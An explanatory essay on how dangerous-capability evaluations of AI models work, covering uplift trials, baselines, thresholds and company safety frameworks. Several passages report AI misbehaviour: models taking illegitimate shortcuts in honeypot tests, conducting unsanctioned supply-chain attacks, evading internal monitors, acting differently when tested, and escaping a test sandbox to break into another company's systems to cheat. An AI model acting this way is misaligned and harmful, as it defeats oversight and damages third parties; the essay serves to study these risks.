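# What dangerous-capability evaluations should test for

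## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable or carry out severe harm if someone, or the model itself, tried. The harms are on the scale of a deliberate epidemic or an attack on critical infrastructure. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and so do some governments and a few independent organisations. The results help companies decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections.

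Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2026, is a typical case. Before release, its testers had to consider whether the model could help a novice towards a biological weapon and whether it could break into a computer network unaided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies the model, covers both. On biology, Anthropic had specialists probe the model and ran automated virology tests. It concluded that the model may be able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background, though it found this "difficult to say with full confidence". On computer security, the company tested the model's skill at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, which is a large part of a break-in but not all of it. It found that the model performed better than any it had previously released.

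### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Both of those answers concern what the model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A dangerous capability and a bad propensity can easily occur separately. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, notes that a perfectly obedient model can help a malicious user do something terrible, while another model may break rules trying to be helpful and pose no great danger.

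Safeguards are also separate from capabilities. They are the measures meant to stop people, or the model itself, from using a capability to cause harm: trained refusals, filters that block dangerous exchanges, limits on who gets access, and security for the model's files. Testers evaluate a safeguard by trying to get past it.

OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, another model of September 2026, included all of these tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a capability test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. To test propensity, OpenAI used "honeypots", extremely hard security tasks in a simulated environment with an illegitimate shortcut within reach. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to take the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. To test safeguards, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are prompts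 written to get round a model's training. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. These figures measure different things, so none can replace another. The ExploitBench score gives no reassurance about safety, and the refusal rate gives some only if the requests Astra didn't refuse are hard to find or not very harmful.

Propensity results seem to depend especially heavily on the setting. Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The scenarios differ, so this does not refute the honeypot result, but it makes it hard to call Astra better behaved in general. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is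 being tested. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model with this ability could behave well just for the test.

Testers often measure capability on a version of the model without its safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a virology question may still know the answer. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only". When testing Mythos 5.1, the company used one for the expert sessions, the trials with people and several of the automated biology tests, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores.

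A second reason to test without safeguards is that safeguards are less durable than capabilities. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute says its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. A developer may also loosen safeguards on purpose. Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers to the general public. Fable blocks certain work in biology and security, and Mythos lets vetted organisations do more of it. A test without safeguards therefore comes closer to the worst case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, many capability tests in biology take place after the main training but before safeguards are added, and safeguard tests follow.

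A drawback of this practice is that the unguarded model differs slightly from the model on sale. Anthropic's helpful-only version was an earlier snapshot that still refused occasionally, and the company thought some of the errors its reviewers complained about might be worse in it than in the final version.

### The forms of test

The simplest form is a set of written questions with a marking scheme, which is one kind of benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute keeps two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models passed the biology figure in early 2024, and their scores have kept rising. Question sets are cheap to rerun on every new model and allow comparison between models, but they become saturated, meaning that scores are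 so high that the test can no longer distinguish between models.

Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with what they would otherwise have. Usually, the organisers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one the model and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. In one trial by the UK institute, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for a virology task, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The effect is large, but CSIS points out that it concerns writing a plan, not carrying one out. Trials also take a lot of work. Anthropic sometimes skips them for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the result would probably not change its view of the risk.

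Agent tasks measure a model's autonomous capability, meaning what it can complete with little or no human help. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps using software tools such as a browser or a terminal. A typical setting is a cyber range, a simulated network that the agent must find its own way through. Testers often summarize the results as a time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. On the UK institute's security tasks, the time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. According to CSIS, the institute reported in May 2026 that the time horizon was doubling every few months.

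In expert probing, or red teaming, specialists use the model as an adversary might and probe further wherever it seems capable. This can reveal dangers that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but the results depend on personal judgement. Anthropic asked its experts to score the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (equal to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

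Letting volunteers build a weapon would be too dangerous, so many evaluations use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each working with a language-model specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from those of the general microbiologists. This suggests that the model supplied much of the missing expertise, although five teams is a small sample. How well success at a proxy task tracks the real danger is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

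### What a score needs beside it

A score is hard to interpret unless you know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation. It can involve prompts, tools, extra training or computing time, and it can change the result considerably. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. The UK institute estimated that, in late 2024, the best outside software built around a model raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40 per cent. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless, which matters most in a rule-out, where a developer uses a low score to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

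A score also needs a baseline, the result of a comparison group such as human experts or people without the model. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images that the nonprofit SecureBio helped to create. The experts who took the test averaged 0.221, which shows that 0.58 is a high score. Developers have not always reported baselines. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on three models, all tested on versions of this test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the human baseline, while those on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 included it but left out the confidence intervals that Google gave. None of the three reports described its elicitation in full.

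The choice of baseline matters for measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by existing tools and other models. A model that only repeats information found in any library adds little risk, even if that information is alarming. CSIS argues that evaluators should therefore first specify the actor and then ask which obstacle the model removes for that actor, since a novice and a state laboratory face very different obstacles.

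A threat model is an account of a route to harm that names the actor, the steps, the obstacles and the outcome. Developers base their capability thresholds on threat models. These thresholds describe levels of capability at which a developer or government says stronger measures are needed. Anthropic has two for biology and chemistry. The lower one concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons, and the higher one concerns replacing the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

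### Where the tests came from and who runs them

By early 2023 researchers were already testing language models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. In May of that year Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres proposed extending these tests to extreme risks, meaning harms such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", roughly the ability to break out of a developer's systems and keep running elsewhere. ARC Evals, which later became the nonprofit METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

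The paper's larger proposal was to tie the tests to decisions, so that worrying results would delay or pause training as well as release. Shevlane and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody can foresee every route to harm, and that too much faith in good results could itself lead a company to release a risky model.

The first company policies of this kind were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes such policies as covering a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks and setting thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient protections in place.

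Developers still do much of the testing. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. In-house testing makes sense because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. The drawback is that the company is examining a product it wants to sell. Government testing began in earnest with the UK institute, which has evaluated models since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the end of 2025.

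Outside evaluators take part in different ways. For Mythos 5.1, METR checked Anthropic's conclusion about how far the model could automate AI research by carrying out its own assessment, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. SecureBio helped write the virology tests, which provides an outside check on the questions but not on the conclusion the developer draws from the results.

### From a test result to a release

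Astra's path to release shows how an evaluation result can lead to a decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after early tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

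Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inconclusive, because the model could have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor on that test too. In expert-led sessions, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

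From then on, the decision depended on propensity and safeguards, and therefore on the honeypot and jailbreak results. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task midway, limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers, and released the model on 3 September. The same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to, a weakness in one of the protections the release relied on. Crossing the threshold had delayed the release and changed its terms but had not prevented it. OpenAI itself had written the threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient.

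The reasoning can be harder to follow when a developer judges that a model falls short of a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5.1, again in two forms, with a guarded version for all users and a less restricted one for organisations that apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the test results, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but objected that it was unclear what score would have changed it. The 2025 comparison of model reports had found the same gap, as none of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion about the model's capabilities would count as false.

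## How evaluators decide which capabilities count as dangerous

Evaluators have to decide which harm they are testing for before they can say what score should worry them. They usually start with an outcome, such as a deliberate epidemic, and a kind of person or group that might try to cause it. They then ask what those people already have, what still stops them, and whether a model would help them overcome it.

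Under its policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for that route to work. A skill that opens no such route doesn't count as dangerous, even if it is impressive.

### From a harm back to a test

CSIS breaks the reasoning into six parts. Put as questions, they are:

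1. What is the harmful outcome, and at what point does it become feasible?
2. Who is the actor, and what does that actor already have?
3. Which obstacle does the model remove or weaken?
4. How much does this change the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of an attempt, or the expertise it takes?
5. What human work and physical obstacles remain?
6. Could the same capability also help defenders?

Evaluators also have to decide how much harm counts as severe. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second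 document's threshold for deaths.

The choice of actor probably changes the answers most. For example, a novice with a basic technical education and no laboratory lacks the knowledge, practical skill, materials and equipment for a biological attack meant to kill many people. A model can supply knowledge and help with troubleshooting, but the novice still has to get the materials and do the work. An uplift trial can test how much the model helps, which may differ between planning the work and doing it. CSIS contrasts the UK AI Security Institute's strong result on written plans with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed multi-stage work.

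A trained expert already has most of what a novice lacks, so a model that explains the basics adds almost nothing. The expert may instead need knowledge of a neighbouring field, or a quick way to search through thousands of possible designs. CSIS gives an example from August 2026, when researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. A novice could not have repeated the project, because it took expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, but a well-equipped laboratory might gain a good deal from the same tools. The higher biology threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a similar group, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few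 hundred top specialists.

A state programme already has staff, money, facilities and legal authority, so a model is more likely to make its work faster or easier to hide than to make it possible. CSIS gives the example of nuclear weapons, citing David Allison and Stephen Herzog's argument that AI may lower knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. AI could also help inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring its use on satellite images. Because states start with these resources, evaluators might learn something about the risk from novices by asking a model textbook questions, but almost nothing about the risk from states.

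Evaluators often turn obstacles into tests by dividing the route to harm into stages. The Frontier Model Forum divides the biological route into six, from the first idea to amplifying the effects of an attack, and asks at each stage whether a model supplies the knowledge required. OpenAI uses five. Testing by stages makes it easier to see where a model helps, but evaluators can't simply add up the scores, because if the actor is stuck at one stage, help with all the others may make no difference.

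An actor's access to the model also matters. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the nonprofit research group GovAI, points out that evaluations have mostly assumed an ordinary public release. They have less consistently considered trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users a less restricted model. These users are often experts, so a threat model built around novices fits them badly.

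### Marginal risk and its baseline

To determine what a model adds, evaluators compare what an actor could do with it to what the actor could do without it. CSIS says its method is similar to the marginal-risk approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

One objection to this approach is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 10 per cent more likely than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases an attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever evaluators update the baseline as the technology improves.

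Developers can avoid this by fixing the baseline, and to some extent they do. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google compares with a world without generative AI. For its higher biology threshold, Anthropic assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, small gains add up, so a model can cross a threshold even if it is only slightly better than the last one. But different baselines make results harder to compare between companies, since the same model would probably show less uplift against 2023 tools than against 2021 tools. GovAI lists differing baselines among the reasons outsiders struggle to compare biological evaluations.

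Developers also use a moving baseline when they decide how much protection is enough. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. That last condition should slow a race to weaken safeguards, though the least careful developer still determines how far the others may weaken theirs.

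Anthropic previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. It has since changed its position, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable worry, but every company can say the same about the others, and then no company takes responsibility for the total risk. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by exposing the company's reasoning to scrutiny, though it doesn't limit the total. The company must say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own share of that risk is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve any decision that rests heavily on marginal risk.

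### Which domains make the list

Every major framework includes chemical and biological weapons, but the frameworks agree much less about the rest. In the EU, the reference text is the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most advanced models, lists four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess these four and are also expected to look for others.

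| Domain | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | European Commission, EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Threshold | Named risk |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Tracked | Threshold | Named risk |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Under research | Lower-level threshold for stealth and situational awareness | Named risk |
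| Manipulation | No threshold | Dropped | Exploratory threshold | Named risk |
| Nuclear weapons | No threshold | Under research | Within the weapons threshold | Named risk |

The table lists the capabilities each document singles out, but each company tests a wider range. For example, Anthropic has no cyber threshold but tested Mythos 5.1 extensively on computer security.

OpenAI gives the most explicit reasons for its choices. It tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and there must be tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm. The harm must also be severe, beyond what anyone could have done with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

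OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion, saying it did not fit the criteria. OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm but did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and said it already bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates misuse.

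Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework for its clearer categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models evading safeguards, while others worried about the changes. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

Google, unlike OpenAI, expanded its list. Google DeepMind (2024) began with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In September 2025 it added "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's view of the risk is still similar to OpenAI's. It calls the threshold exploratory, expects the harm to develop more slowly than in other domains, and thinks social defences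 could work. The two companies seem to disagree mainly about whether a slow and poorly understood harm belongs on the list.

Legal requirements have since led OpenAI to take up harmful manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as one of four risk categories, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI still describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand, because influence operations involve how people use a model over time.

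OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons in 2025 for different reasons. It accepted that the potential harm was severe, but noted that building a working weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a good reason to think the added risk is low, but the secrecy only explains why OpenAI can't measure it. Requiring good tests will tend to favour dangers that are easy to test for, so a domain's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is safe.

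Developers have also changed how they treat autonomy. In 2025, OpenAI split its old autonomy category, keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked risk. It moved long-running independent action and self-replication to a research category because the threat models for those two were not yet mature. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. It stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger for stronger protections because it had concluded that the capability levels it first chose did not require them. It also added a threshold for AI research, which has been hard to define and which it revised again in July 2026.

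The lists of dangerous capabilities will probably keep changing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its models had broken into another company's systems and Astra had approached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### What experts contribute

Severe attacks are rare, so developers have few past cases to learn from and rely heavily on expert opinion about which threats are plausible. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders approves the threat models, with input where appropriate from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. Anthropic usually seeks comments on its risk reports from trusted outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum drew up its stages with staff from member companies and outside experts in AI and biology. None of the three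 organizations says how many experts it consulted or how much they disagreed, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the consultations.

The EU Code requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on shared forecasts and surveys, but they have to state their assumptions. This at least lets outsiders check the forecasts later.

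In a survey from September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked more than 100 national security experts about AI. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that 70 per cent thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states, and worried more about pandemics than about chemical attacks.

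The survey supports putting biology on the list, but it doesn't show how much testing biology deserves. The 70 per cent includes both people who think the risk has already risen and people who only expect it to. "Meaningfully" could mean anything from a slight increase to a very large one, and expertise in national security is not the same as laboratory experience.

### Which domain should come first

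Biological capabilities count as dangerous because an attack could be so severe. OpenAI gives biological tests priority over chemical ones for this reason, and warns that a new, highly lethal biological agent that spreads easily could kill millions of people, with few defences available to society. Google also stresses that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. This argument holds even if an attack is unlikely, because a small rise in the probability of a bad enough outcome justifies a lot of testing.

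People who put cyber offence first cite how quickly AI is advancing there. CSIS argues that progress is faster in this domain because attacks happen entirely on computers, and because developers can easily check whether code works and train models on the result. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level, reached that level in cybersecurity, which fits this view. But the same skills also help defenders. CSIS notes that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. Google cites the potential for automated defence as a reason not to require the most expensive security for models with dangerous cyber skills.

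Automating AI research does no direct harm, but Anthropic argues that this alone could speed up progress so much that all the threats on its list develop very quickly. Its policy mentions other fields where rapid automation could be dangerous, such as energy and robotics, but the company tests AI research for now because this probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. Google recommends its highest security level, 4, for models that can fully automate AI research, compared with 2+ for weapons, cyber offence and manipulation. These levels concern only protecting a model from theft or tampering, so they are not a complete ranking of the risks, but they show how seriously Google takes the possibility that someone could use a stolen model to build much stronger ones.

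Sceptics reply that attackers are often stopped by the lack of something a model cannot supply, and CSIS itself makes much of this case. A model can write propaganda and explain how to enrich uranium, but the attacker still needs an audience that trusts the source, or the uranium. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. The 153-person trial also gives it some support for novices in biology, though only for models of mid-2025. It is much weaker for cyber offence, where an agent with a terminal can carry out most of an attack itself, and for experts and states that already have laboratories.

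Evaluators also cannot assume that the remaining obstacles will stay in place. Someone who wants to turn a digital design into biological material may have to order synthetic DNA, and screening those orders is one of the main barriers CSIS wants governments to preserve. The US government issued a screening framework in 2023 and was due to update it by August 2025. According to CSIS, the update was still unfinished a year after that deadline.

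## Helping a person versus acting alone

A model can contribute to severe harm by instructing a person, who then does the laboratory work or runs the attack, or by doing the work itself as an agent. CSIS covers both when it asks what a model can enable an actor, "or, in some cases, itself", to accomplish.

When a model helps a person, evaluators want to know how much difference the help makes, since even excellent advice adds little if the person could have finished the job anyway. When a model acts alone, evaluators want to know how much of the job it completes.

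| | Helping a person | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | The person's results with the model, compared with their results without it | What the model completes unaided |
| Comparison group | Similar people with the internet and other ordinary tools | Skilled people doing the same task |
| Main limits | The user's questions, hands-on skill, materials and intent | Reliability over many steps, access to tools and money, containment |
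| Main safeguards | Refusals, filters, vetting of users | Restricted permissions, isolation, monitoring, a way to stop the agent |
| Malicious user | Needed for deliberate misuse | Not needed |

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that the agent succeeds is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If a person watches the agent and corrects half its errors, the error rate per step falls to 2.5 per cent and the chance of success rises to 0.975^20, or about 60 per cent. If the person corrected nine errors in ten, it would rise to about 90 per cent.

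Small improvements in the model also have large effects. If its success rate on each step rose from 95 to 99 per cent, the agent would finish the whole task without supervision about 82 per cent of the time, more than double its previous rate.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so the chance of getting one right doesn't depend on how the earlier ones went. It also assumes that every step is equally hard and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. For these reasons, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as only a baseline.

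Success at one step can fail to be independent of success at another simply because an agent is better at some tasks than others. If it gets every step right on half its tasks and 90 per cent of steps right on the other half, its average is still 95 per cent per step, but it completes about 56 per cent of 20-step tasks, instead of the 36 per cent expected if steps were independent.

Real agents have done better on long tasks than the simple formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated business software. Success on the 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than predicted from success rates on single subtasks. Part of this gap probably comes from the design of the test. The grader checked only the end result and those earlier subtasks that later ones depended on, so an agent could skip some of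 the 20. Successful runs on the longest chains typically took only 14 calls to the software.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a person, so doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that time-horizon data cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and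 found that accuracy fell on the opening steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. An agent's record on short tasks may therefore overstate how well it would do the same steps inside a long one.

Because these effects push the figure in different directions, 36 per cent is only a rough starting point. The value of a supervisor seems more certain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often could not recover from the first one. As long as that remains true, a person who can spot mistakes helps a lot.

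The formula also describes a single attempt. With five independent attempts, the agent that succeeds 36 per cent of the time would succeed at least once about 89 per cent of the time. Wan and colleagues found that their models differed by only seven percentage points in how often they passed a task at least once in five tries, but by 44 points in how often they passed all five. A business needs consistent success, but an attacker may need to succeed only once, provided that failed attempts use few resources and nobody notices them.

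### What this means for testing

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing people without the model, people with it, and the model alone. If the model alone does as well as people using it, they may only be passing on its answers, and the result is better evidence of what the model can do by itself than of how much it helps people. But a model that does badly alone can still help a great deal, for example by supplying the one fact a person lacked.

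Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, dividing performance with the model by performance without it. This makes different kinds of score comparable but hides the size of the change, since rises from 1 to 5 per cent and from 15 to 75 per cent are both fivefold. The ratio also becomes infinite when people without the model score zero, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a harmful task newly possible for someone and needs the closest scrutiny. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a 2026 commentary on Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz also worries less about modest speed-ups than about people doing things they could not do before. In a small trial, though, a score of zero without the model may only mean that nobody happened to succeed.

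An agent's score needs a different kind of comparison, and it depends on the agent's budget. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a September 2026 commentary, looked at a test in which the model and human participants each had to design RNA sequences. It estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with more computing time.

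A plan with one gap could be very useful to a person who can fill it, but an agent working alone may be unable to get past the gap. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as completing a task. Wan and colleagues found that, excluding tasks that no model passed, 77 per cent of failing runs had put the software into the correct final state and failed only in delivering the answer. Those are real failures for a business tool, but an agent that damaged a system and then failed to report the result correctly would still have done the damage.

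The safeguards worth testing also differ. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work repeatedly without making the answers worse. Mowshowitz objects that someone with only one obstacle left might get past it in a single conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure about this and says its filters are also meant to block brief requests.

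Those filters matter less when a model acts alone, because nobody has to make a harmful request. Anthropic lists measures against sabotage by its own models, such as restricting their access, reviewing code and monitoring internal use. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why such measures are needed. According to CSIS, models taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. People had set the test, but no malicious user had asked for a break-in. In such cases the model's propensities matter as much as its capabilities, and a test can cause harm if the containment fails.

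### Help for novices and help for experts

A supervisor can correct only the errors they recognize, and a novice may recognize very few. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

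A trial with novices is weak evidence about experts, partly because of task difficulty. A task hard enough to challenge an expert may leave novices at zero with or without the model, while a task suited to novices may leave experts near full marks. In both cases the measured uplift is close to zero, even if the model would help a great deal on a more suitable task. Uplift is also often measured as the ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it, so an expert who succeeds 80 per cent of the time unaided cannot show an uplift above 1.25. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts could not match that ratio on any task where they already score above 25 per cent.

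Tests of whether a model can help experts are also harder to grade. Tests of help for novices mostly concern known agents and established methods, so graders have something to check an answer against. A novel design has no answer key, so evaluators have to rely on specialists' judgement. The *Review* agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the company's higher biology threshold. But it objected that the conclusion depended too heavily on subjective assessments, possibly from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom covered chemical weapons.

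Results for experts are an equally poor guide to results for novices. A model that gives sound guidance on textbook methods but poor ideas for frontier research could help a novice a lot and a specialist hardly at all. A program that designs proteins could do the reverse, because a novice would not know how to use its output. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* limits its analysis to individuals or very small groups engineering a virus to cause an epidemic, and warns that other threats, such as misuse by states, need separate analysis.

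Anthropic presumes that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups seeking known weapons, since they could already make them. Mowshowitz replies that making the job much easier still matters. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that states may gain little in relative terms, but that the gain could matter more in absolute terms once states combine it with specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. Their argument seems only partly right to me, because it shows that a small relative gain is no reassurance without showing how large the added danger is.

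Protecting against experts probably burdens legitimate users more than protecting against novices. Filters aimed at novices can focus on known weapons, but an expert's dangerous question may look like ordinary research. A September 2026 Associated Press story on the website of radio station WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that safeguards on earlier models mostly targeted content that might help novices recreate known bioweapons, while those on newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of biological research questions that have both beneficial and harmful uses.

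### When people and agents work together

Many plausible cases combine the two routes. One person might direct a large number of agents, supplying the goal, the money and the accounts, and stepping in when an agent gets stuck. Poor reliability offers less protection here, because the person can run many attempts. An agent with a 2 per cent chance of breaking into any one network has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success across 100 networks. This again assumes that the attempts are independent, and a defence that all the networks share could stop every attempt. One person also cannot check a hundred agents as closely as one, so a useful test would record how much supervision each success took.

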